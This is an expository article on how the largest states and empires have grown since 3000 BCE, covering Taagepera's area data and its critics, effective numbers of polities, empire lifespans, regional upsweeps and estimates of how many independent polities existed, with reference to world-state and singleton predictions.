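# The growth of the largest political units and predictions of a world state

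## What counts as a political unit, and how its size is measured

For most of the human past, nearly everyone lived in a band or village that answered to no outside authority. The first territorial states, Upper and Lower Egypt, formed shortly before 3000 BCE, and the larger was about the size of South Korea. Today about two hundred states divide almost all the land outside Antarctica. *More People and Yet Fewer States*, by the political scientists Rein Taagepera and Miroslav Nemčok, the opening chapter of a 2024 book, estimates that the world's population has grown from 10 million to 8 billion while tens of thousands of tribes and states have given way to a few hundred. Other estimates of the original number of tribes and states are much higher. Political units have grown for five thousand years, which raises the question of whether they will keep growing until only one remains.

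How close the world has come to having a single ruler depends a good deal on what counts as a political unit and how its size is measured. In the 1920s the British Empire covered more than a quarter of the Earth's dry land. Around 1800 China under the Qing dynasty covered about a ninth, but it held a much larger share of the world's population than the British Empire did at its height. The world was therefore closer to having a single ruler in 1920 than in 1800 if size is measured by land area, but further from it if size is measured by population.

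### Polities, states and empires

A polity is any self-governing political unit. *Rise of the war machines*, a study of pre-industrial military technology using the Seshat databank of past societies, applies the word to everything from an autonomous village to an empire, however loosely organised. A chiefdom, which falls between a village and a state, joins several villages under one permanent chief. A simple chiefdom has one level of authority above the village, while a complex chiefdom has lesser chiefs who serve a paramount chief.

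The usual definition of a state goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber, who in a 1919 lecture described it as the community that successfully claims a monopoly of legitimate physical force within a territory. The word "legitimate" matters because bandits use force inside every state, but only the state can authorise it.

Taagepera's measurements underlie most of the later work on this subject. *Size and Duration of Empires* (Taagepera, 1978) defines an empire as any large sovereign entity whose components are not themselves sovereign, whatever its internal structure or official name. The United States is therefore an empire, but the European Union is not, because its members remain sovereign. This definition groups Rome, the Mongols and Victorian Britain together even though they governed in very different ways. However, it allows comparison across five millennia without first having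 to agree on what deserves to be called an empire.

Sovereignty is harder to apply to earlier periods. In *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, Taagepera (1997) acknowledged that the concept fits best in the early 1900s, when recognised states had claimed all dry land outside Antarctica and supranational bodies had not yet complicated it. In feudal Europe, no single authority had exclusive control over a territory. His working definition of polities was therefore the differently coloured patches in historical atlases. He argued that this was less flippant than it sounds, because people agree in recognising faces they could not define, and a researcher who takes borders from atlases has less room to adjust the data to suit his model. Where the old maps are blank, he assumed that small polities filled the space, some of them no bigger than a family.

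### World states and singletons

Under Weber's definition, a world state would be a single polity with a monopoly on legitimate force over the whole inhabited Earth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced a wider notion, the singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. The agency's powers would include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

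A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could meet these conditions, but the definition does not mention governments, and Bostrom treats an ordinary world government as only one type of singleton. His other examples are a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers reward one another and enforce it, and a world whose cultures have all converged on the same fundamental values. A singleton's inhabitants could still pursue different goals, much as citizens of a liberal state do. For Bostrom, all these cases share an ability to solve global coordination problems, such as arms races.

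The definition of a singleton is also stricter than that of a world state in one respect. A world state that a civil war could split in two would meet Weber's definition until it split, but it would not meet Bostrom's, because the first power he requires rules out successful rebellion. No past empire had that power. A government of Earth would also fail his test if independent space colonies lay within reach. The historical record therefore bears directly on the prospects of a world state but only indirectly on those of a singleton, which could be a dominant machine or a universal moral code and so need not appear on a map. Bostrom still cites the long-term trend to support his view that a singleton is more likely than not.

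### Territory and the atlas method

A polity can be large in territory, in its share of the world's population or output, or in how much of its nominal territory it can actually govern. The last of these, effective control, is closest to what people mean when they ask whether one power might rule the world, but it is also the hardest to measure.

In 1978, Taagepera chose to measure empires by area because researchers can measure it, although it has only a very indirect bearing on political importance. Population has a closer bearing, but for most of history the figures are largely guesses. Political scientists care about power, but any number for it would be, in his words, "pure guessing". He preferred genuine data on a concept of limited importance to pseudo-data on a crucial one. He also argued that a large but powerless empire would soon cease to be large.

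Taagepera's reassurance is only partly right, because his own tables contain an exception. The Ottoman Empire grew from 4.25 million square kilometres in 1817 to 5.2 million in 1829, while its power was failing. It had lost Romania and conquered Sudan. Taagepera noted in 1997 that the weakening empire lost rich and populous land in the Balkans and offset the lost area by expanding deeper into the Sahara.

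Taagepera measured most polities on maps from about fifteen historical atlases, using a planimeter, an instrument that gives the area of an irregular shape when its tip is traced around the outline. For others he counted squares. Where a map lacked a scale, he worked it out from the distance between known landmarks. For many ancient empires he first had to piece together a map from the conquests and losses described in encyclopedias. His unit is the square megameter (Mm²), or one million square kilometres. The Earth's dry land, excluding Antarctica, covers 133 Mm². He told readers to expect an error of 10 percent on every area, and gave a wider range where his sources disagreed.

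That margin covers only the tracing of a boundary, so he also needed rules for choosing which boundary to trace. He counts a territory from the earliest date from which it paid tribute without interruption, even if the conqueror never absorbed it, and stops counting it when its growing autonomy first becomes noticeable. In doubtful cases, he favors the larger or more durable entity.

These rules can give different results. For the Islamic Caliphate in 847, Taagepera recorded 4.6 Mm² under the caliph's control and 9.5 Mm² under his formal suzerainty; by 900 the figures were 1.0 and 6.2. His curve uses the smaller figures, so he measured the Caliphate by actual control. He measured the Soviet Union after 1945 by legal form, leaving out Poland, Hungary and the other satellites because they remained formally distinct members of the international community, regardless of Moscow's power over them.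 Under this method, the size of a hegemon, a state that leads others without absorbing them, excludes the states it leads.

### Old maps and missing empires

Many later studies rely on these lists, so errors in the lists carry over into those studies. *The Imperial Curve of Large Polities* took its data from a database at the University of California, Riverside, that drew on Taagepera, and it cites several earlier studies that used the same figures.

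In Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera's Lists of Largest Empires*, Sean Manning, an ancient historian who spent years on the literature about Persia, traced some of Taagepera's figures to their sources. He had time to check one area, that of the Achaemenid Persian Empire. The current figure of 5.5 million square kilometres comes from Taagepera, who relied on an American atlas of 1968. Manning added up the areas of the modern countries once inside the empire, leaving out a few marginal ones, and got 6.9 million, about a quarter more. The total depends heavily on whether one counts the deserts on either side of the Nile, and he could not tell whether the atlas had included them.

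The Median empire is a worse case. The lists put it at about 3 million square kilometres around 600 BCE, making it the largest in the world at that date. In the 1980s Heleen Sancisi-Weerdenburg began to question whether such an empire had existed. Excavators have found no monumental buildings, standardised storehouses or royal stamps, and by the 1990s most specialists had concluded that it had not existed. If they are right, the jump in the size of states in the middle of the first millennium BCE still took place, but it came with the Persian empire, some decades later than the lists show.

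The lists also omit some empires, though fewer than critics first thought. Taagepera expected "errors of omission" and asked for corrections. In 2006 Peter Turchin, Jonathan Adams and Thomas Hall checked the consolidated list against the atlases in their university library and reported that it lacked eight large empires. Manning repeated the number and then withdrew it in Book and Sword's *A Correction on Lists of Empires* (2020). Four of the eight, including the Kushan and Gupta empires of India, were in Taagepera's original articles, and only Aksum, Srivijaya, the Western Xia and the Marathas were absent. By Manning's revised count, 59 of the 65 empires in the later lists come from Taagepera. He was more troubled that the later lists changed the areas of about ten empires without saying which map justified the change. Most of these areas grew or shrank by about half, one tripled, and one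 shrank by six-sevenths.

A newer dataset, *Cliopatria* (Bennett, Mutch and colleagues, 2025), makes the sources easier to trace. It converts 508 hand-drawn maps into digital outlines of more than 1,600 political entities from 3400 BCE to the present, which anyone may download and recompute. The results still depend heavily on the conventions for drawing borders. The British Empire covers 10.35 million square kilometres in 1859 in this dataset, but 23 million in 1850 in Taagepera's figures, which include all of Canada and Australia. Most of the difference is probably due to Bennett and colleagues drawing boundaries conservatively in thinly settled country to follow actual settlement.

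The largest polity grew from about 0.1 Mm² to about 35 Mm², a factor of 350. Plausible changes to where borders are drawn might alter an area by a factor of two, but they would not erase that increase. The criticisms matter more for claims about the date of a particular jump or the exact slope of a fitted curve, which depend on details that the critics have shown to be shaky.

### The effective number of polities

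Counting polities instead of measuring the largest one raises another problem, because a plain count gives Nauru the same weight as Russia. Taagepera's remedy came from the study of party systems, where he and Markku Laakso had devised an "effective number" of parties. Applied to land, it is

N = A² / Σ Aᵢ²

where A is the total area and Aᵢ the area of each polity. In words: square the total, then divide by the sum of the squares of the parts.

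In Taagepera's example, four polities hold 45, 29, 21 and 5 percent of the land. The total squared is 100² = 10,000, and the squares of the shares add up to 2,025 + 841 + 441 + 25 = 3,332. Dividing the first by the second gives N = 3.00, so land is as concentrated among these four polities as it would be among three equal ones. If one polity held all the land, N would be 1.

Squaring the shares gives large polities most of the weight, so N can be estimated well even when little is known about the small ones. Suppose the shares are 53, 17, 9, 9, 8, 3 and 1 percent, which again gives an N of 3.00, but the sources preserve only the first two. If the unknown 30 percent belonged to two polities of 15 percent each, N would be 2.82. If it were split among many tiny ones, N would be 3.23. The true value must lie between these two figures, and their midpoint is very close to 3.00.

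The same example shows that the effective number, N, cannot distinguish a balance of power from near-domination by one power, which matters for the question of a world state. N is the same for three equal powers as for one power with 53 percent of the world and six lesser ones.

Squaring also magnifies errors in the areas of the largest units. If Persia covered 5.5 Mm² in 500 BCE, its land alone limits N to at most 585. Manning's figure of 6.9 Mm² lowers that limit to about 370. The correction is large for a single date but modest in a series where N begins, on Taagepera's estimate, near a million.

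One can compute N for anything that has a world total. For 1975 Taagepera found 21 effective polities by area, 14 by population and 10 by gross national product, so wealth was more concentrated than population, and population more than land. He expected population to give a lower number than area, because large states tend to take in the most densely settled regions. He also predicted that the population number would be the square root of the area number. His reasoning was thin, since he knew only that the population number had to lie between 1 and the area number, and took the geometric mean of those limits. *More People, Fewer States* (2024) still presents this as a law with a wide zone of variation around it. The trends fitted over five millennia come fairly close to the law, but it describes the world since 1945 poorly. For 1975 it gives 4.6 effective polities by population, while Taagepera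 found 14.

### The British Empire and Qing China compared

The four yardsticks can rank the same two empires differently.

| Yardstick | British Empire, 1920s | Qing China, about 1800 |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | 35.5 Mm², 27% of dry land | 14.7 Mm², 11% of dry land |
| Share of world population | about 23% (1913) | about 37% |
| Share of world output | a little under a fifth (1913) | about a third (1820) |
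| Effective control | dense in Britain and the settled parts of the Dominions, thin in India and most of Africa | thin in the Chinese provinces, thinner in Inner Asia, almost nil in the tributary kingdoms |

Both areas come from Taagepera, and both should be reduced. The Qing figure includes Burma, Nepal and Annam (now part of Vietnam), whose rulers sent tribute to Beijing but governed themselves. Without them it falls to about 13.2 million square kilometres. Canada and Australia make up half of the British figure. Taagepera counts them as British until 1945, although a 1926 imperial conference had declared the Dominions equal in status to Britain. Without them, the British lead shrinks to 17.8 million against 13.2 million.

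The order reverses when the two are ranked by share of world population. Taagepera took the Chinese share from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's atlas of population history, and it covers the territory of present-day China. The British share is calculated from the economist Angus Maddison's figure of 412 million people in the empire in 1913. The British Empire had more people in absolute numbers, since the world's population had about doubled by then, but share is the relevant measure for whether one polity could encompass everyone.

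Output is the least reliable of the three numerical rows. The standard source is the Maddison Project, which continues Maddison's work but has regional estimates only from 1820, according to Our World in Data's *Gross domestic product (GDP)* (2024). Its data are arranged by country, so users have to add up the totals for empires themselves. The shares in the table come from Maddison's own older estimates, which give China about a third of world output in 1820. For 1913, they give Britain and India about 8 percent each, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand together another two or three percent. The remaining colonies would add a little more. The current database uses newer series for China, and the estimates also depend on the choice of prices. Bolt and van Zanden (2024), in *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, compared three price benchmarks for incomes before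 1940, found biases in them, and kept the 1990 benchmark with amendments. Still, China's share would have to fall by about two-fifths before the ranking changed.

Nobody has a series for control comparable to Taagepera's for area. *The Autonomous Power of the State*, a 1984 paper by the sociologist Michael Mann, provides the most useful distinction here, between despotic and infrastructural power. Despotic power is the range of things that rulers can do without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions throughout the territory. The two vary independently. A Qing emperor could have almost any subject put to death but had no means of learning what most of them earned. A British government of the 1920s could do very little without Parliament, but it could tax incomes, register births and send a letter to every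 household in the country.

The contrast is weaker outside the British Isles, and by this measure British India in 1920 resembled Qing China more than it resembled Britain. The Qing administered China proper through roughly 1,300 county magistrates, each responsible for a couple of hundred thousand people. The Indian Civil Service had just over a thousand officers for an Indian population of about 300 million, and princes ran the internal affairs of about two-fifths of the land. Magistrates and district officers had clerks and constables under them, but left much of daily life to landlords, lineages and village headmen.

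Atlases show land that a state claims but barely governs in the same solid colour as the rest of its territory. The Australian desert and the Canadian tundra count in full towards the British Empire's record size, and Manning wondered in Book and Sword whether one should credit Canada in 1900 with Arctic and interior districts whose inhabitants did not accept its rule. Infrastructural power depends on roads, records, officials and fast messages, and a ruler who is short of these can hold a vast territory only by demanding little of its inhabitants.

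## The area of the largest empires since 3000 BCE

The Old Kingdom of Egypt, which united the Nile valley around 2850 BCE, covered about one five-hundredth of the Earth's dry land. The British Empire at its height covered more than a quarter. The table below shows some of the largest states from Egypt to the present, using areas from the lists that Taagepera published in 1978 and extended in 1997. The shares of dry land exclude Antarctica.

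| State | Date | Area (Mm²) | Share of dry land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old Kingdom Egypt | 2850 BCE | 0.25 | 0.2% |
| Akkad | 2250 BCE | 0.8 | 0.6% |
| New Kingdom Egypt | 1450 BCE | 1.0 | 0.8% |
| Assyria | 670 BCE | 1.4 | 1.1% |
| Achaemenid Persia | 500 BCE | 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Han China | 50 BCE to 100 CE | 6 to 6.5 | 5% |
| Islamic Caliphate | 750 | 11.1 | 8.3% |
| Mongol Empire | 1309 | 24 | 18% |
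| British Empire | 1920 | 35.5 | 27% |
| Russia | since 1991 | 17.1 | 13% |

The growth was uneven. Persia was about four times as large as Assyria had been at its peak, whereas Han China, six centuries later, was only slightly larger than Persia. The Mongol Empire more than doubled the Caliphate's record, and the British Empire was one and a half times as large as the Mongol Empire. The area of the largest state has fallen since the 1920s. Russia, the largest state today, covers less than half as much land as the British Empire did, less than the Mongols held in 1309, and about as much as the Russian Empire held in 1800.

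The early figures are much rougher than the later ones. *Size and duration of empires growth-decline curves, 3000 to 600 b.c* (Taagepera, 1978) puts the Old Kingdom at 0.25 ± 0.1 Mm² and Assyria at 1.4 ± 0.3 Mm². Most of the uncertainty comes from deserts and short campaigns. New Kingdom Egypt comes to 1.3 Mm² if both are counted generously, but 0.7 Mm² if only land under firm control is counted. Assyria reached 1.4 Mm² only while it held Egypt, which it lost within about fifteen years. That may be why Taagepera (1997) gave 1.1 Mm² as the maximum before 650 BCE. All of these estimates are far below Persia's 5.5 Mm².

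The table omits the Xiongnu, steppe nomads north of China who may have held more land than the Han. Taagepera's 1978 ranking lists them at 9 Mm² around 180 BCE, a size they kept for only about twenty years. *Polity Upsweeps and Collapses Inventory Appendix* (Inoue, Álvarez et al., 2012) lists 4 Mm² for almost the same date. The Xiongnu's borders are hard to determine because historians usually work out an ancient empire's borders from the cities it captured, and the steppe had few.

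### Steady growth or three jumps

Taagepera plotted the area of the largest empire on a logarithmic scale, where growth at a constant percentage rate appears as a straight line. The plot zigzags upward, and he offered two interpretations of it.

On one reading, the rise is continuous. Taagepera drew his trend line through the peaks because, he argued, a peak may show how much land the political organisation of its time could hold together, while the troughs are more or less accidental. He also added up the areas of the three largest empires at each date, because one empire often grows by taking land from another, which leaves the total unchanged. This sum rises more smoothly than the area of the largest empire alone. Forecasts of a world state extend curves of this kind.

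On the other reading, the series has three jumps with plateaus between them. There is no evidence of a state much larger than 0.01 Mm², the area of one Egyptian nome, or district, before about 3000 BCE. The kingdoms of Upper and Lower Egypt raised the figure about tenfold, and their union then more than doubled it. For most of the next two thousand years, the largest state covered between 0.3 and 1 percent of dry land. The second jump came around 600 BCE and the third around 1600 CE, when Russia expanded across Siberia and Spain across the Americas. *How Top States Have Become Larger* (Taagepera and Nemčok 2024) links the three phases to changes in the speed of messages, and *More People, Fewer States* therefore calls them the ages of Runner, Rider and Engineer empires.

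Both readings could be right. Taagepera compared the series to the record for human speed, which has risen through horses, steam engines, cars, aircraft and rockets. Each technique reached its limit, but the record kept rising because another replaced it. However, if growth is continuous, the area of the largest state should keep rising at about its past pace, whereas if growth comes in jumps, the largest state should stay near its present size until something new allows rulers to hold more land.

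The best evidence for jumps is the size of the largest state in periods of fragmentation. A record may be due to one exceptional conqueror, but the low points show how much territory more ordinary rulers could hold. In 750 BCE the largest state was Assyria, at 0.4 Mm², which was no bigger than Egypt had been in 2400 BCE, so the gains made in between had not lasted. After 500 BCE the largest state never fell below about 2.3 Mm² in Taagepera's series, a size that no state had reached before about 600 BCE.

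This floor then hardly changed for two thousand years. The largest state covered 2.5 Mm² in 200 BCE, 2.5 in 950 CE and 2.3 around 1200, when the Jurchen empire of northern China was less than half the size Persia had been seventeen centuries earlier. The record size more than quadrupled over the same period, so continuous growth fits the peaks better, while a plateau fits the troughs.

The floor is a little less certain than the series suggests, because around 900 it depends on Tibet. Taagepera listed Tibet at 2.8 Mm², although two of his atlases suggest that it had collapsed by then. Without Tibet, the largest state would have been the Samanid emirate in eastern Iran and Central Asia, at just under 2 Mm². That is below the floor but still well above Assyria's 1.4 Mm².

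Removing the doubtful Median empire from the lists, however, strengthens the case for a jump. Without it, no state in the decades between Assyria's fall and the Persian conquests exceeded about 0.65 Mm², and by 500 BCE Persia covered more than eight times that area.

Taagepera doubted whether a new phase began in 1600. In 1978 he wrote that it had not lasted long enough for anyone to be sure, and that it might only continue the previous phase. In 1997 he added that the British Empire was no greater an advance on the Mongol Empire than the Mongol Empire had been on the Caliphate, so the peaks show no clear break. His case for a third phase depends on the floor having risen again. In 1978 eight states each covered more than 2.5 Mm², and he thought it unlikely that all would break apart at once.

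The end of the Soviet Union partly tested that argument. It reduced the territory ruled from Moscow from 22.3 to 17.1 Mm², yet Russia, the world's largest state, is still more than seven times the size of the Jurchen empire. The minimum size of the largest state therefore seems likely to have been higher since 1600, but four centuries is short compared with the two thousand years of the previous plateau.

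Even if the minimum size of the largest empire has risen, new records for area may be harder to set. Many of the largest empires grew by taking nominal control of nearly empty land, as Sargon of Akkad did with the desert between Mesopotamia and Syria, and the Mongols with the steppe. States have now divided up all such land outside Antarctica. As Taagepera pointed out, a state can now set a new record only by conquering or merging with another.

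### How long empires last

Empires have become larger without lasting longer. Taagepera defines an empire's duration as the time it spends above half its stable maximum size, which avoids having to decide when a slowly fading state ended. For 78 major polities that had already risen and fallen, the median duration was 130 years, with no trend over five millennia. Only sixteen polities lasted 300 years or more. Iran under the Parthians and Sasanians, which he counts as one polity, lasted 700 years, and the Ottoman Empire lasted 390. By the same measure, the far larger British Empire lasted about a century.

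*Growth–Decline Patterns and Durations of Empires*, another chapter of the 2024 book, also finds no increase. It gives a typical duration of 180 years for the top empires and 100 years when it includes lesser but still major states. These figures probably differ from the earlier 130 years because the counts cover different states.

Empires that grew slowly tended to last somewhat longer. Taagepera measured rise time, R, as the number of years an empire took to grow from 20 to 80 percent of its maximum size, and related it to duration, D, by the formula

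D = 25√R

An empire that rose in 25 years would then last 125 years, and one that rose in 100 years would last 250. The correlation between rise time and duration is weak. Russia had the longest rise in Taagepera's data, at 235 years, which gives a duration of about 385 years and an end around 2050. Taagepera warned that half of all large polities last longer than the formula predicts. Still, he thought Russia was entering a dangerous phase, partly because it had already lasted so much longer than the median.

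More recent work casts doubt on whether an empire's age helps predict how much longer it will last. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) analysed the start and end dates of 168 empires. Their mean lifetime was 298 years and their median was 210. These figures are longer than Taagepera's durations partly because they include the years an empire spent below half its peak size. The lifetimes fit an exponential distribution, in which an empire's chance of ending in a given year does not depend on its age. With a mean of 298 years, about 28 percent of the empires that existed at the start of a century would end during it, whatever their age.

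Ciliberti's statistical test was lenient because he estimated the curve's only parameter from the same data he was testing. His dates also depend on debatable choices, such as treating Rome and Byzantium as one empire but each Chinese dynasty as a separate one. However, Samuel Arbesman had found the same pattern in 2011 among 41 ancient empires from Taagepera's lists, with a mean lifespan of about 220 years.

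If the pattern is real, it is probably because empires compete with neighbours who keep adapting, so an old empire gets no lasting advantage from having survived. A world state would have no such neighbours, so the lifetimes of past empires are an uncertain guide to how long it would last. They do show that the increase in territory did not by itself make empires more durable.

### Population and the square root law

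The world's population was about as concentrated in large states around 100 CE as it was in the nineteenth century. Taagepera estimates that the effective number of polities by population had fallen to about 5 by 100 CE. It then fluctuated without a clear trend, returned to about 5 after 1800, and rose to 15 by 1995.

Much of this is due to China. For most of the time since 400 BCE, more than a quarter of humanity has lived in the territory of present-day China. The share was 35 percent in 200 CE and 37 percent in 1800. Whenever a single state ruled China's core lands, it was by far the most populous in the world. In 800, Tang China had about 50 million people and the Caliphate about 34 million, although the Caliphate had more than twice as much land.

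Taagepera and Nemčok nevertheless write that the most populous state's share of the world's people has grown exponentially. A trend line through the whole five thousand years slopes upward mainly because of growth in the first three thousand. Upper and Lower Egypt together had about a million people when the world had perhaps 14 million, or around 7 percent. China's share in 200 CE was five times as large, but it barely rose over the next sixteen centuries, and India, the most populous state today, has only about 18 percent.

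The same chapter relates population to land through what it calls the square root law. The most populous state's share of world population tends to be the square root of its share of dry land:

population share = √(land share)

A state with 4 percent of the land would have 20 percent of the people, since the square root of 0.04 is 0.2. As in Taagepera's law for the effective number of polities, the reasoning is that the population share should lie between the land share and 1, and the square root is the geometric mean of those limits. Under this formula, a state must quadruple its share of the land to double its share of the people.

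Qing China fits well. It held 11 percent of the land in 1800, which predicts 33 percent of the people, and its actual share was about 37 percent. India has 2.4 percent of the land, which predicts 15 or 16 percent of the people, a little below its actual share. The fit is worse for Tang China in 800, whose predicted share is 15 percent and actual share was about 23 percent.

Taagepera and Nemčok exempt "area empires", which are the largest in territory but not in population. The British Empire was one. The law would predict that it had more than half of the world's people, given its 27 percent of the land, but it had less than a quarter, slightly fewer than China. The exemption makes the law less impressive, because empires with vast, thinly settled lands are the most likely to break it.

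### Upsweeps in separate regions

Taagepera treated the whole world as one political system from the beginning, even though the Americas had almost no contact with Eurasia for thousands of years. He argued that the assumption would be justified if a single model fitted the data. In *Power and Size*, Chase-Dunn and Inoue (2017) regard this kind of approach as a major mistake, because states developed at different times and in different ways in different regions. They instead follow the largest state within each network of states that fight and form alliances with one another.

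There is enough data for five such networks. The Egyptian and Mesopotamian networks merged around 1500 BCE into one called the Central network, which expanded to include South Asia around 1000 CE and East Asia around 1830.

Within a network, the largest state usually grows and declines, and then it or another state returns to about the same size. Chase-Dunn, Niemeyer and colleagues call this the normal cycle in *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses*. An upsweep is a much larger rise, which Chase-Dunn and Inoue define as a peak more than one-third above the average of the three previous peaks. An upswing is any rise, and an upsurge is an upsweep that soon falls back to the old level.

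Inoue and colleagues counted 59 upswings, of which 22 were upsweeps, and 58 downswings, of which 19 were downsweeps, in which the largest state shrank well below earlier low points. The table gives the upward movements and the correlation that Chase-Dunn and Inoue found between date and the size of the largest state over roughly the same periods. A correlation of 1 would mean that size rose in a straight line, and 0 would mean that it had no linear trend.

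| Network | Period | Upswings | Upsweeps | Upsweeps by the stricter rule | Correlation with date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesopotamia | 2800–1500 BCE | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0.48 |
| Egypt | 2850–1500 BCE | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Central | 1500 BCE–1991 CE | 27 | 7 | 5 | 0.72 |
| East Asia | 1300 BCE–1830 CE | 17 | 8 | 5 | 0.59 |
| South Asia | 420 BCE–1008 CE | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.07 |

The stricter rule compares each peak with the largest of the previous three instead of their average, which reduces the total from 22 to 13. Both totals count the Mongol Empire twice, once in the Central network and once in East Asia. Tang and Qing China barely qualify even under the looser rule, exceeding the average of the previous peaks by 34 and 33 percent respectively. The data come mostly from Taagepera, so the counts are a new analysis of his series, not an independent check on it.

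Both rules count some peaks that aren't new records as upsweeps, because an old record drops out of the comparison after three more peaks. Akkad reached 0.8 Mm² around 2250 BCE, sixteen times the size of Lagash, previously the largest state in Mesopotamia. Yet Mitanni, a kingdom in northern Mesopotamia, counts as an upsweep in 1450 BCE with only 0.3 Mm².

*Upsweep Inventory* (Álvarez, Inoue and colleagues, 2010) had proposed a separate category of long-term upsweeps, which must exceed every previous peak in the region by more than a third. This test is more useful for judging whether states are moving towards global size. Only four of the eight East Asian upsweeps pass it: the Western Zhou, the Xiongnu, the Western Han and the Mongols. Britain passes if the Mongol Empire covered 24 Mm², as Taagepera estimated, but not if it covered 29.4 Mm², as Inoue and colleagues list.

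The regional series also show that the jump around 600 BCE began in western Asia, with Persia, and did not happen everywhere at once. The largest state in East Asia first reached 4 Mm² about three centuries later, under the Xiongnu around 176 BCE. South Asia's only upsweep was the Maurya Empire, which covered 3.7 Mm² around 260 BCE, and the size of the largest state there shows almost no trend over the next twelve centuries.

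The growth of the largest states did not make these networks more unequal over time either. Chase-Dunn and Inoue found no long-term trend in the political scientist David Wilkinson's ratings of how power was distributed in each network, on a scale from no dominant powers to a single empire. Wilkinson had rated the Central network only for 1500 to 700 BCE, so the result leaves out Persia, Rome and the Caliphate. For East Asia, however, the comparison runs from 1000 BCE to 1800 CE. The largest state there grew more than tenfold in that time, but there was no lasting shift in power towards a single empire.

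## The number of independent polities since the Neolithic

For most of the time since farming began in the Neolithic, nobody recorded how many independent communities existed. The number cannot be inferred from the areas of the largest empires, so researchers estimate it by dividing the world's population or land area by the size of a typical band or village. The result depends heavily on the size they assume.

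Taagepera estimated the number of independent polities in about 3200 BCE, shortly before the first states. He supposed a family, band or village controlled an area of about 10 by 10 kilometres, which a person can cross on foot in two hours. The Earth's 133 million square kilometres of dry land have room for 1.3 million such areas. With about 14 million people alive, each would have had about ten inhabitants. His lower limit was about 100,000 units, which would mean groups of about 100 people, each loosely controlling 1,000 square kilometres. He thought that was too large for hunters and gatherers.

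An estimate based on a real village comes close to his lower limit. In *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, a 2005 lecture, Robert Carneiro described the Kuikuru of central Brazil, farmers he began studying in 1953. They lived in one politically independent village of about 145 people. If everyone in 3200 BCE had lived in villages of that size, there would have been about 97,000 villages. The true number of polities was probably higher, because many people still lived in smaller bands. In a world of 10 million people, the "tens of thousands" of tribes and states in *More People and Yet Fewer States* would have to average at least 100 people each.

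### Why the number first rose

In 1978, Carneiro published the best-known estimate of how the number of independent polities changed over time. As Taagepera reports it, the number rose from fewer than 200,000 around 9000 BCE to a peak of about 600,000 around 1000 BCE, then fell steeply. In his lecture, Carneiro put the peak at about half a million around 1500 BCE, a small difference for estimates this rough.

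The number of independent polities rose at first because villages split when they reached a certain size, so population growth produced more villages rather than larger ones. War had much the same effect where land was plentiful. Carneiro argued that in Amazonia, the losers of a war could move away and start a new village about as good as the old one.

On the coast of Peru, short rivers cross one of the driest deserts in the world. Once farmers had filled a valley, a defeated village had nowhere else to go and had to submit. Carneiro argued in *A Theory of the Origin of the State* (1970) that states arose through force, not enlightened self-interest. In his account, the first chiefdoms arose in such confined places, beginning in Mesopotamia around 5000 BCE. Elsewhere villages kept splitting, so the number of independent polities continued to rise for several thousand years. It began to fall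 only when larger polities absorbed villages faster than new ones formed.

The number of polities could fall quickly as chiefdoms absorbed villages. The Polynesian island of Futuna formed a chiefdom of about ten villages, while Powhatan's chiefdom in Virginia included 163 when the English arrived in the early 1600s. On Carneiro's 1978 figures, the number of polities tripled to 600,000 over the 8,000 years before 1000 BCE, then fell to about 200 over the next 3,000 years, an average of one halving every 260 years.

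The estimated peak of 600,000 units in 1000 BCE may be too high. McEvedy and Jones's population atlas gives about 4 million people for 10,000 BCE and 50 million for 1000 BCE. At the earlier date, 200,000 units would have averaged about 20 people, a plausible size for a foraging band. At the later date, 600,000 units would have averaged about 83, but that average includes the millions of people in Egypt, China and other states. The independent communities must therefore have been smaller, perhaps half the size of the Kuikuru village, which is possible if many of them were bands or hamlets. If most were farming villages as large as the Kuikuru's, the peak would have been below 350,000.

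### Effective numbers since the first states

Taagepera's effective number, which gives large polities most of the weight, was already falling while Carneiro's count was still rising.

| Period | Effective number of polities by area |
|---|---|
| Before the first states | 100,000 to 1 million |
| 3000 to 650 BCE | about 10,000 when empires were growing, at times over 100,000 when they broke up |
| 500 BCE | about 600 |
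| 500 BCE to 1600 CE, when empires broke up | close to 1,000 |
| Mongol Empire, about 1300 | 30 |
| 1925 | 9 |
| 1975 | 21 |
| 1990 | 19 |
| 1995 | 24 |

The two measures diverge because one large state is enough to lower the effective number. New Kingdom Egypt covered 1 Mm² around 1450 BCE, which by itself limited the effective number to about 17,700 (133² divided by 1²), however many villages existed elsewhere. Carneiro's count was at or near its peak at that time. Most polities were still villages, but a few states had begun to hold a noticeable share of the land.

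The early figures could be wrong by a factor of ten, and even the recent ones are approximate. No large state changed size between 1975 and 1990, so the fall from 21 to 19 is probably due to slightly different data.

### Modern lists of states

Researchers disagree widely about the number of states in the nineteenth century, even though the standard lists begin in 1816. The oldest of these lists still in wide use comes from the Correlates of War Project, which collects data for research on the causes of war. According to the project's *State System Membership List Codebook* (2024), to be listed before 1920, a state needed more than 500,000 people and diplomatic missions from both Britain and France. Since 1920, it has needed either membership of the League of Nations or the United Nations, or more than 500,000 people and missions from two major powers.

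The political scientist David Singer and the historian Melvin Small, who developed these criteria, wanted to count states large enough to take part in world politics and free enough to act for themselves. They used recognition by Britain and France as a shortcut because most other governments followed those two. They also made exceptions, such as leaving out India until independence because it did not control its own foreign policy, even though it belonged to the League. Raising the population threshold to one million would have removed twelve states, including Uruguay and Hanover, from the count for the whole period before 1920.

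The diplomatic test matters more. The project lists only 23 states in 1820, all in Europe and the Americas. It omits Qing China, which had more than a third of the world's people.

*A revised list of independent states since the congress of Vienna* (Gleditsch and Ward, 1999) dropped the requirement for European diplomats. According to Our World in Data's *Sovereign state*, it counts a state as independent if the state administers its territory with relative autonomy and if local actors and other states consider it independent. The main list includes only states with at least 250,000 people, and a separate list covers the smallest states.

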